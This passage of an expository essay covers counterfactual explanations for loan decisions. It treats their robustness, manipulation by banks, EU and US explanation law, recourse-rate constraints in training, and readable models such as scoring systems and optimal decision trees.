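They computed cards only for single trees, although applicants most need the extra information when the model is complicated. In a forest, each counterfactual falls in a small box where every profile gets the same score, so it nearly always has some stable region. But with hundreds of thresholds per feature, that region might be only a few dollars wide. To guarantee a larger region, the bank could use an exact solver to search it for a profile that the forest refuses. If the solver proves that none exists, the region is safe. For a large neural network, the same proof may take too long.

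A card can at least show the applicant that her region is too small to be useful, but it doesn't show whether following the advice would make her more likely to repay. Putting 100 marks in a savings account probably wouldn't. Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help lenders comply with Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems to clear and meaningful explanations. This is softer than their position in the 2025 paper, where they found it hard to imagine local post hoc explanations in their current form being appropriate for regulation.

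### Advice that has to survive change

The ranges on a card describe the current model. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, sorts the ways counterfactuals can be unstable into four kinds and lists 35 methods for dealing with them.

| What varies | Example | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The bank retrains its model before she reapplies | 18 |
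| How precisely she acts | She saves $13,900 instead of $14,000 | 9 |
| The input | A nearly identical applicant gets different advice | 5 |
| Which of several equally accurate models the bank uses | The advice works for one and fails for another | 3 |

A method is robust if its counterfactuals stay valid under such variation. Robustness nearly always requires a larger change from the applicant. If her debt stays at 2 and she can only raise her income, the size of the extra change can be calculated from the linear loan formula.

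| What the advice has to survive | Raise she needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 |
| Missing the target for income and for debt by $1,000 each | $12,500 |
| A total change of 0.1 in the weights on income and debt | $12,600 |
| A change of 0.1 in both weights | $13,700 |

**Changes to the model.** Banks retrain their models on new data, and sometimes have to delete a customer's data and retrain without it. Upadhyay and colleagues' ROAR (2021) looks for counterfactuals that still work after such changes. At each step, it finds the small change in the model's weights that makes the current counterfactual least likely to produce the desired outcome, then adjusts the counterfactual to work better on the changed model. Because ROAR uses gradient search, it can settle on a counterfactual that requires the customer to change more than necessary.

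*Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) gives an exact method for linear models and models such as logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability. If the opponent has a fixed total amount of change to distribute over the weights, putting all of it on the feature with the largest value does the most damage. That leaves only two possible opponents per feature, one who raises its weight and one who lowers it. The algorithm finds the best counterfactual against each and keeps the best overall.

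Kyaw and colleagues measure results by the "price" of a counterfactual, which is a penalty for falling short of approval under the worst model plus a multiple of the change required. On German credit data, the exact method had an average price of 0.68, compared with 0.83 for ROAR. On loans to small businesses, the prices were 0.27 and 0.44. When the multiple was a tenth as large, they were 0.03 and 0.26. Poor search therefore explains some of the apparent increase in price from requiring robustness. But they also report that even the best robust counterfactual can have a much higher price than an ordinary one, so part of the increase is real. The optimal price on the German data rose from 0.68 to 0.80 when the opponent could change every weight by the full amount.

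Kyaw and colleagues claim the guarantee for a family of ways to measure how much a model changes, but the argument they sketch works only for the sum of absolute changes. With straight-line distance, the opponent does more damage by changing several weights at once. For non-linear models, the algorithm first fits a line near the applicant, as LIME does, and such lines often misplace the decision boundary.

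Other methods require a margin, such as a predicted probability of repayment of 0.7 when the threshold is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues report that a high score alone may not be enough for complex models. Some methods therefore sample profiles around the counterfactual and require them all to have high scores that vary little. This is close to Günther and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual's stability, except that sampling can miss a small region of refused profiles. For neural networks, integer programming can provide firmer guarantees, but it takes more computing time.

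**Competition between applicants.** A bank can also invalidate its own advice by giving it to many people. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) describes four people who apply for two places. The two with the highest scores get in, and the other two learn that they needed a score of 0.51. Both reach that score and reapply, but a newcomer with a higher score also applies, so only one of the two who followed the advice gets a place.

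Ceccon and colleagues train a program by trial and error in a simulated market to set a higher target that should still be enough several rounds later. A second program works out how each person can reach it. They judge the advice by its reliability and feasibility. Reliability is the share of people who got in, among those who followed the advice successfully, and is one half in the example. Feasibility is the share of rejected people who managed to follow the advice and reapplied. A very high target would make the advice reliable, but few people would reach it, so the program has to balance the two. Their method achieved a better balance than existing ones, but only in simulations with artificial applicants whose features don't affect each other.

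**Imprecise action.** Jiang and colleagues give the example of someone who is told she needs an income of £55,000, reaches £55,100 and is refused again. She might reasonably doubt that the explanation had anything to do with the decision. The bank can protect her by recommending a profile well inside an approved region. This also gives her some protection if the model is retrained, because a small shift in the decision boundary is less likely to change her result.

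For some models, any method that gives each person a single piece of advice must sometimes give very different advice for slightly different inputs. Suppose a bank approves loans of up to two years or at least four years, and applicants can change the length of their loan by at most a year and a half. Someone who asks for 2.1 years can only succeed by shortening the loan, and someone who asks for 3.9 years can only succeed by lengthening it. The advice has to switch somewhere in between, so two applicants with almost the same request will get opposite advice. The bank can make the switch less abrupt by offering both options wherever both would work. Leofante and Potyka's 2024 method, which Jiang and colleagues list, also uses diverse sets of counterfactuals to make explanations more robust.

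Models trained on the same data can be equally accurate overall but treat individuals differently. Jiang and colleagues report that counterfactuals computed for one of these models often fail for the others. If a bank lets three models vote and all three refuse an applicant, a counterfactual that changes two of the votes reverses the decision, but it is a poor explanation of why the third model refused her. Jiang and colleagues propose choosing the models and counterfactuals together. Their method looks for a group of models that agree on the decision and whose counterfactuals also work for each other, and lets that group decide. This instability doesn't matter for an applicant who will soon reapply to the same single model, but it matters more for a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about borrowers in general, since the explanation may reflect chance differences in training.

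### Models trained to mislead

An organisation can also create instability on purpose. Slack and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that someone can train a model to look fair to an auditor who compares counterfactuals, even though one group can get recourse much more easily.

Suppose two refused applicants have the same finances but belong to different groups. An auditor runs a gradient search for each of them and finds that both need a raise of $10,000. But the bank has trained its model so that adding $30 to an applicant's recorded savings before the search begins leads the search to a different counterfactual, which requires a raise of only $2,000. The bank makes this adjustment only for members of one group, and the auditor, who doesn't know about it, sees equal treatment.

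To train such a model, the bank adds terms to a training objective that already rewards accuracy. The added terms reward the model for counterfactuals that are equally distant across groups when the search starts from the real inputs, and for close ones when it starts from the favoured group's adjusted inputs. A bank could also use its training objective to reduce differences between groups.

The manipulation works because the result of a gradient search can depend on where it starts. If the auditor could run an exact solver on the model, it would find the $2,000 counterfactual. Otherwise, the auditor can repeat the search from many slightly different inputs. If changing the input by $30 cut the counterfactual from $10,000 to $2,000, that would be a clear warning, though an honestly trained model with a complicated boundary could also produce such a drop.

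### What people learn from counterfactuals

We ultimately need experiments on people to learn whether explanations mislead them. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, cite a review that found only one in three studies of counterfactual explanations tested them with users, often with too few participants.

Their own experiment compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones. They recruited 100 people online to play a game called Alien Zoo, in which players choose combinations of five plants to feed a group of aliens. A decision tree determined from the diet how fast the group grew or shrank, and the players had to discover what the aliens needed. Growth depended on the amount of one plant, but only if the player had also chosen a suitable amount of either of two others. The remaining two plants had no effect.

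After every two choices, players saw what they could have chosen for a better result, six times in all. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw plausible ones taken from the data used to train the tree. Kuhl and colleagues measured learning by the size of the alien group and the time players took to decide. Afterwards, they asked players which plants mattered and how useful the feedback had been.

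Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from the plausible ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because realistic examples would give players a better picture of the data. The survey showed no difference in how the groups rated the experience, so a company that only asked customers whether they liked their explanations would have missed the difference in learning.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual plausible when it resembles what really happened, so the closest counterfactuals may have seemed more plausible to the players than those that met the technical definition. A simpler possible explanation is that a counterfactual taken from the training data may differ from the player's choice in plants that have no effect, which makes it harder to see which change mattered.

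The result is good evidence against assuming that technically plausible counterfactuals are easier to learn from, but it is weaker evidence about loans. The players had no prior beliefs about what aliens eat, whereas a loan applicant may dismiss advice that describes an impossible borrower. The players also received feedback six times and could test each idea immediately, while an applicant usually gets one explanation and may need years to act on it. Finally, the game measured whether people could get good results from the model, which is a related but different skill from predicting its decisions on new cases.

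A companion study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), used the same game to compare counterfactuals with no explanation. Kuhl and colleagues report that the closest counterfactuals helped players. This is some evidence that people can learn from single counterfactuals, even though a single counterfactual is uninformative by the standard of the 2025 theorem. The two findings are compatible because the players saw several counterfactuals for a tree of depth 4, and bounded trees are among the models for which even one counterfactual is informative.

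The study most relevant to explanation cards, by VanNostrand and colleagues (2024), tested how the type and presentation of a counterfactual affect lay people's understanding. Günther and colleagues cite it as evidence that people understand regions, such as "savings above 100 marks", more easily than single points. An explanation card contains regions, but its reader also has to keep track of several conditions and exceptions. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether people who read a card make fewer mistaken inferences.

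## Turning a demand for explanation into a constraint on training

An explanation card describes a model that the bank has already trained. The bank can also decide before training what it must be able to explain, and train the model to make that possible. To do so, it needs a requirement precise enough for an engineer to check, and the laws that give refused borrowers a right to an explanation do not contain one.

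### What the law asks for

When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals in 2017, it was unclear whether European data protection law included a right to explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her not creditworthy. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

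An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought the agency should give the woman it had scored the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. She is entitled to a plain explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data, however complex the calculation. If the agency considers part of this a trade secret, it must show that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

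The Court added that the judges in Vienna could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court thus accepted something very like a counterfactual as one possible explanation, but didn't require it. A company that sent only a single counterfactual would still be taking a risk. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A loan applicant who is told that $10,000 more income would have been enough doesn't learn that the bank also looked at her debt.

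The right is meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. It does not oblige a company to leave them a way to get a better decision next time.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use certain high-risk systems. According to Günther and colleagues, the explanation covers the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. BEUC, a consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, writes in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations should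 enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

It is unclear when people can start relying on Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. Based on the text alone, the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit models as high-risk are among those postponed, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027. Even then, the Act will cover private companies' existing high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after that date,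 so a bank that does not significantly change its existing model may never have to explain a decision under Article 86.

Article 13 is the Act's closest provision to explanation by design, and it also applies to credit models from December 2027. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, so in lending it benefits the bank rather than the applicant.

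In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say the applicant's score was too low, but it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough.

None of these laws requires a counterfactual, recourse or a readable model. A bank could comply with all of them while using a neural network that leaves most refused applicants no realistic way to get a loan, as long as it explained each refusal properly. Technical standards may eventually add some detail in Europe. Günther and colleagues report that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them for the AI Act, and that companies that follow the published versions will be presumed to comply.

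### From a vague demand to a test

In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) observe that laws often require explainability without defining the details. Their method is to consider the audience, the setting, the harm the system could do and the applicable law before turning to technical tools. In their example, engineers investigating why a semi-autonomous car didn't slow down for a cyclist need a detailed record of how it made its decisions, while the driver only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake.

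In the last step, the designer weighs the costs of an explanation when choosing its form and level. Beaudouin and colleagues hold that explanations are socially useful only when their benefits exceed their costs. The 2025 judgment limits how far a European company can take this argument, because the complexity of a calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. Cost can still influence the form of the explanation.

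LIMPID, a research project on explainability by design hosted at Télécom Paris, proposes turning the properties of a good explanation into measures and using them both to evaluate a model and to train it. The properties it lists include faithfulness, consistency and robustness to adversarial changes, though the project acknowledges that researchers do not agree on what the list should contain.

In the loan applicant's case, the bank has to specify who receives an explanation and for which decisions, what property the explanation must have, how to measure that property, and how good the result has to be. The answers depend on what the applicant wants to do with the explanation. The thresholds in this table are illustrative because no law sets them.

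| | To contest a refusal | To reapply |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The refused applicant | The refused applicant |
| Decisions | Every fully automated refusal | Every refusal |
| Property | She can tell which data the bank used, and how | She has recourse |
| Measure | Share of test readers who answer questions about this correctly | Recourse rate |
| Threshold | 90% | 50% |

The recourse rate is the share of refused people who have recourse within a given budget, which the bank also has to state. Suppose it decides that within a year an applicant can raise her income by at most $10,000 and cut her debt by at most $5,000, and that the two changes together may not exceed $10,000. The loan model computes 2 × income − 3 × debt − 4, in units of $10,000, and approves scores of 0 or more. The plan that raises the score most is to cut debt by $5,000 and raise income by $5,000, which adds 3 × 0.5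 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5 points. Anyone who scores below −2.5 therefore has no recourse within this budget.

| Income | Debt | Score | Best score within budget | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | −3 | −0.5 | No |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −0.5 | No |

If these four are the only people the bank refuses, its recourse rate is 50% and the model just meets the requirement.

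Such a requirement is much narrower than a full specification of what a model should do. LIMPID reports that writing a full specification is the hardest part of certifying a neural network, because traditional software testing compares a program with its specification. The bank can check the recourse rate without one.

### Where a condition can act

A bank can impose a condition on its model at several points between choosing the data and using the model.

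The bank can remove a feature that applicants can't change, such as age, from the model's inputs. Counterfactuals will then never include a change in age. But applicants may still be unable to make the other changes, and the model may rely more heavily on features that correlate with age.

The bank can restrict the model's form by requiring that the weight on income is never negative and the weight on debt is never positive. If a training step breaks this rule, the program sets that weight to 0. The finished model then satisfies the rule for every applicant, including those unlike anyone in the data. Restricting the form can also make a single counterfactual informative.

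Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures how badly the model's predictions fit past outcomes. The bank can add a term that increases the loss when the model breaks the condition. This works for properties that are hard to build into the model's form, such as the recourse rate, but the trained model may still break the condition.

The bank can generate extra training cases by copying the records of customers who repaid, raising the income in each copy, and labeling the copies as repaid too. Training on these cases teaches the model that extra income shouldn't hurt an applicant, but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow this rule between or beyond the generated cases.

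Before release, the bank can measure the property on the finished model and refuse to use the model if it falls short. This test doesn't improve the model, but it works for any kind of model and any property the bank can measure.

LIMPID plans to train a predictive model together with an explanatory model, so that a poor explanation changes the predictive model as well. It criticizes post hoc methods because they only approximate what a system does and can't improve it. LIMPID also suggests that, after release, an unsatisfactory explanation could block the system's use or trigger a warning to the user. A bank could apply this by sending a refusal to a loan officer whenever its solver finds no plan within the budget.

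### Penalties and hard constraints

Write θ for the model's weights, L(θ) for its loss and R(θ) for its recourse rate. A penalty adds the share of refused people without recourse to the loss, multiplied by a number γ that the bank chooses:

minimise L(θ) + γ (1 − R(θ))

A hard constraint instead excludes every model below a required rate r:

minimise L(θ) subject to R(θ) ≥ r

A large enough gain in accuracy can always compensate for taking away people's recourse under a penalty, but never under a hard constraint. The penalty and the constraint can also select different models, as a choice between three candidates shows. Model A has a loss of 0.10 and a recourse rate of 0, model B has 0.16 and 0.5, and model C has 0.20 and 1. The table gives the penalised objective for each.

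| γ | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.200 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.200 | A or C |
| 0.15 | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.200 | C |

No value of γ selects B, because B beats A only if γ is above 0.12 and beats C only if γ is below 0.08. As γ rises, the choice switches from A to C at 0.10, so a bank that tuned γ carefully would conclude that it must choose between recourse for no one and recourse for everyone. The constraint R ≥ 0.5 excludes A and selects B, because B has a lower loss than C.

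The reason is that B lies just above the straight line from A to C on a graph of loss against recourse rate, and this kind of penalty can only select points on or below that line. At B's recourse rate of 0.5, the line passes through a loss of 0.15. If B's loss were 0.14, the penalty would select B for any γ between 0.08 and 0.12.

Part of the trouble is that the penalty keeps rewarding improvement beyond the 50% that the bank asked for. The bank can penalise only the shortfall from its threshold:

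minimise L(θ) + γ max(0, 0.5 − R(θ))

Model A now scores 0.10 + 0.5γ, while B and C have no penalty and stay at 0.16 and 0.20. Any γ above 0.12 selects B. But the bank can't know how large γ must be until it has trained some models.

A dual variable automates that search. It is a penalty weight, written μ, that rises while the model violates the constraint and falls when the model has room to spare. Training alternates between two steps:

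1. Find the weights that minimise L(θ) + μ (r − R(θ)).
2. Replace μ with max(0, μ + η (r − R(θ))), where η is a small positive number.

Suppose the bank can train a model with any recourse rate it likes, at a loss of 0.10 + 0.10 × R². For a given μ, the first step then selects R = 5μ. With r = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the method proceeds like this:

| Round | μ | Recourse rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
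| 2 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.106 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.438 | 0.119 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

The final μ also measures how much the loss would increase if the requirement were slightly stricter. At μ = 0.10, raising the required rate by one percentage point would increase the loss by about 0.001. A bank and a regulator could use that figure when arguing over the threshold.

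The method doesn't work with models A, B and C. It selects A at first, and the shortfall raises μ. Once μ passes 0.10, it selects C, which exceeds the requirement and so lowers μ again. Training therefore alternates between A and C and never selects B. The bank could toss a coin for each applicant to choose between A and C. The average loss would be 0.15, which is 0.01 lower than B's, and the average recourse rate would be 0.5 if both models refuse equally many people. But two people with identical files could then get different decisions, and an applicant who followed the advice from C might be assessed by A when she reapplied. B is therefore the better choice for a bank that wants to explain its decisions, despite its slightly higher loss.

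A neural network may not have a smooth trade-off like the one in the table, so a bank that trains one with a dual variable still has to check that the trained network meets the constraint. The bank can also impose the constraint by training many candidates, discarding those below 50% and keeping the one with the lowest loss. It has to generate the candidates by some method other than varying γ in the original penalty, because no value of γ produces B.

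If no model can meet the constraint, μ keeps growing and selection leaves no candidates. The bank then learns that its requirement is unattainable with these features and this kind of model, whereas training with a penalty always returns some model. The drawback of a hard constraint is that only meeting the threshold counts, so a rate of 49% is treated as no better than 0, and 90% as no better than just meeting the threshold. A constraint is suited to a minimum that the bank owes its applicants, and a penalty to an improvement that it would like but could do without.

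The recourse rate is also hard to use directly in a loss. It changes only when somebody gains or loses recourse, so its gradient is usually zero. Engineers therefore train on a smooth substitute, such as the average amount by which refused people's best scores within the budget fall short of approval. Of the four people refused by the loan model, two fall short by 0.5 and the other two have no shortfall, so the average is 0.25. If training halved both shortfalls, the average would drop to 0.125, but the same two people would still have no recourse.

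### Meeting the measure without helping anyone

Even the recourse rate is only a proxy for what applicants need. Suppose the bank has 20 applicants, refuses the four in the earlier table, and approves the other 16, six of whom score below 1. It then raises the score needed for approval from 0 to 1. The six now fall short by at most one point, so they all have recourse. Of the original four, only the person with income 3 and debt 1 is still close enough to have recourse. Seven of the ten refused people now have recourse, so the rate has risen from 50% to 70%, even though six people have lost their loans, one has lost her recourse, and nobody has gained anything.

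The bank can also raise the rate by adding a bonus for having a savings account, as in the earlier example of gaming. If the bonus is 3 points and none of the four has an account, the rate becomes 100%. Or the bank can leave the model unchanged and double the budget by declaring that applicants can manage twice as much change.

Each of these tricks has a remedy. If we count everyone who is either approved or has recourse, the total falls from 18 of the 20 applicants to 17 when the bank raises its bar, so this measure gets worse, as it should. The bank can list only actions that improve repayment. Someone outside the team that trains the model can set the list and the budget in advance. A determined bank could probably find other tricks, whatever measures are used.

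This objection is right about any single number, but it doesn't justify going back to the vague demand. If a bank promises "meaningful" explanations, it is hard to show that it has broken its promise. If it publishes its recourse rate, action list and budget, a critic can point out that the budget is unrealistic or that approvals have fallen. LIMPID calls the ability to measure and demonstrate compliance an important missing element in approving machine learning for critical uses.

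### What a release test adds

A test before release helps most when it measures something that training did not directly reward. If training used the average shortfall, the test can count the people who have recourse, with an exact solver where the model allows one. An exact solver also helps against models trained to make a gradient search find misleading counterfactuals. The test can include conditions left out of the loss, such as a minimum approval rate. The bank can also give explanations to readers and ask what they understood, which is the only way to find out whether an explanation is intelligible, as the Court of Justice requires.

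The test needs a large enough sample of applicants whose records were not used in training. Suppose 52% of a random sample of 400 refused people have recourse. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 50%. A cautious bank would want about 55% in a sample of that size before it treated the requirement as met.

The test becomes less reliable when the bank repeats it on many models. Suppose the bank trains 20 models that each have a true recourse rate of 48%, and tests each on its own sample of 400 people. Each model has about a 23% chance of scoring 50% or more by luck, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%, so if the bank releases the first model that passes, it will almost certainly release one that doesn't meet the requirement. The bank should compare candidates on one set of applicants, then test the chosen model once on another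 set that nobody has used.

A pass also applies only to the people in the sample and the version of the model that was tested. LIMPID therefore calls for repeating the same measurements throughout a system's life. The bank would measure the recourse rate again after each retraining and whenever the population of loan applicants changes.

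## Models restricted to a readable form

A release test estimates a property of a model from a sample of people. The bank can check some properties on the model itself if its training algorithm may choose only among models that a person can read. Such a model needs no separate explanation, because people can follow the calculation that produces the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes the training problem as a search through a family of readable models for the one that minimises

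share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

Size is the number of parts in the model, such as the rules in a list, and λ is the extra error the designer will accept to remove one part. With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds up a few small whole numbers, so a person can use it without a calculator. Physicians have made hundreds of them by hand. Burgess built an early one in 1928 to predict parole violations, and it gave people points for being a "recent immigrant". A readable model can be unfair, but anyone who read this one could see the unfairness without an audit.

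Rudin shows a scoring system that an algorithm produced. It uses five yes-or-no questions about age and past arrests to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. For example, being 18 to 24 adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and having two or more prior arrests adds one.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

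A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, scores 2. If one of those arrests is a clerical error, he can work out from the printed sheet that his correct score is 1 and that his predicted risk falls from 73.1% to 50%.

The algorithm, RiskSLIM, comes from Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. It chooses whole-number weights, for example between −5 and 5, that minimise

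(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × (number of features used)

Here yᵢ is 1 if person i was arrested and −1 if not, and sᵢ is the person's total score, including a constant that is the same for everyone. In the table the constant is −1, so the man with a score of 2 has s = 1. His term in the sum is 0.31 if he was arrested and 1.31 if he wasn't. C is the increase in average loss that the designer will accept to remove one feature.

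Fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them to whole numbers can produce a poor model. If three features each have a weight of 0.4, rounding sets all three to 0. Before rounding, having all three features raised a person's total by 1.2, enough to move a risk of 50% to 77%. *FasterRisk* (2022) reports that a related shortcut, using a strong penalty to force most weights to zero, also gives poor models.

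RiskSLIM solves for whole-number weights directly. The loss is a curved surface over the possible weights, and RiskSLIM approximates it from below with flat planes.

1. It finds the whole-number weights that minimise the approximation plus the charge for features. Because the planes lie below the true loss, this minimum is a lower bound on what any allowed model can achieve.
2. It computes the true loss at those weights and adds a new plane that touches the surface there.
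3. It repeats this until the best model found matches the lower bound.

On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features, this simple version stalled in round 86 and still had a poor model after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's improved version adds planes while the solver is dividing up the possible weights. It came within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and reached it in just under four hours. They report solving many real problems in minutes, but *FasterRisk* calls scalability RiskSLIM's major challenge.

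When the solver finishes, it has proved that no model within the same limits has a lower objective value on the training data. If the model is still inaccurate, the bank knows that a better search wouldn't help, because the limits are too strict or the data too weak. The limits can also include requirements like those in a specification, such as approving one group at no less than 80% of another group's rate. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) adds a limit on the number of questions, since one question about age can supply several yes-or-no features. The proof doesn't cover new people, so a court would still have to test whether about 73% of those who score 2 are arrested.

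### Trees that list every counterfactual

Suppose the bank uses a decision tree with five leaves, again in units of $10,000.

| Debt | Income needed for approval |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | Above 3.5 |
| Above 1.5, up to 3 | Above 5.5 |
| Above 3 | No income is enough |

The applicant with income 4 and debt 2 gets a refusal. Only two leaves approve anyone, so all her counterfactuals lie in them. She can reach the first by cutting her debt from 2 to 1.5, and the second by raising her income from 4 to just over 5.5. If her debt is fixed, she can only raise her income. Someone whose debt is fixed at 3.5 has no counterfactual. Readers can also confirm from the table that earning more or owing less never turns an approval into a refusal. For a forest of 100 trees, finding each of these answers requires a solver.

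Decision trees are usually trained greedily. The algorithm picks the best first test, then the best next one, and never revisits a choice, so it can miss two tests that are useful only together. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) instead minimises the share of errors plus a penalty λ for each leaf. It uses branch and bound, an exact search method that discards whole groups of candidate trees.

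With λ = 0.01, suppose the best tree so far has five leaves and misclassifies 12% of past customers, for a total of 0.17. The algorithm is considering a partial tree with four leaves, and the finished ones misclassify 14% of customers. Further splits can't undo those errors or reduce the number of leaves, so every completion will total at least 0.18, and the algorithm drops them all. It can also ignore any test that fewer than 2λ of the customers reach, here 2%. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) limits the optimal tree to 0.17/0.01 = 17 leaves, because with more, the penalty for leaves alone would exceed the best total. The remaining search breaks into smaller problems. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) explains that the best tree after a given first test consists of the best shallower tree for each of the two groups the test creates.

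*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. Optimal trees had far fewer nodes than greedy trees and predicted about as well, though the greedy trees were slightly better. Using exact search to find the optimal tree therefore mainly makes the model easier to read.

The list of counterfactuals is exact by construction, but deciding whether the thresholds are sensible takes testing and judgement. The German credit tree in the explanation-card example was a single readable tree, yet opening a checking account could still lead to a refusal.

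### Additive and monotone models

A generalized additive model replaces each weight in a linear formula with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + …

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), scoring systems are a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive models. The best-known recent additive model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It builds a curve for each feature from many small trees that use only that feature, and stores the curve as a lookup table. It can also add tables for selected pairs of features.

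Suppose the bank's two tables are as follows, the constant is 0, and it approves totals of 0 or more.

| Income | Points | Debt | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | −2 | Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | Above 1.5 | −1 |
| 5 to 7 | 1 | | |
| Above 7 | 0.5 | | |

The applicant's total is −1. She needs one more point, which she can get from an income between 5 and 7 or a debt of at most 1.5. The table also has a defect, because with her present debt, an income above 7 brings her total to only −0.5. This may be because a few high earners among past customers defaulted.

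A monotone restriction guarantees that points never fall as income rises, which rules out that last entry. But a model can be monotone in income and still combine its features in ways nobody can follow, so Rudin places models with only this restriction at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum.

In an additive model, income has the same effect on the score whatever the debt, unless the model includes a table for that pair. The bank must test whether the model leaves out interactions that matter. EBMs fit the single-feature tables first, then choose pairs by how much they reduce the remaining error. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, points out that this method can give low priority to two features that are informative only together.

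### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that designers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

That argument works against LIME and other approximations, but a counterfactual that the bank has checked with the model is true. Rudin separately objects that the most useful counterfactual is the change that is easiest for the particular person, and the bank rarely knows which change that is. The person may not know either until she tries to get a raise. A readable model lets her look through all the options and choose, as the applicant could with the five-leaf tree, though it doesn't supply the missing information.

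Her other arguments concern how people use models. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors but leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

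Rudin offers a list of three rules as an alternative to COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but it gives little evidence about whether readable models can match complex machine learning, because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand and it would be readable if its owner published it.

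She claims more generally that when the data consist of meaningful features, complex and simple models often perform about equally well after preprocessing. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped more, because the team could then find and fix faults in the data.

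Rudin also offers a reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. Finite data usually can't single out one best model. If a model makes errors on 12% of 1,000 test customers, the margin of error is about two percentage points, and many different models may fall within it. Rudin calls the models whose accuracy is close to the best a Rashomon set, and argues that a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. This isn't guaranteed, since a set can be large without containing any model that fits on a page.

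Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs as well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### What the comparisons show about accuracy

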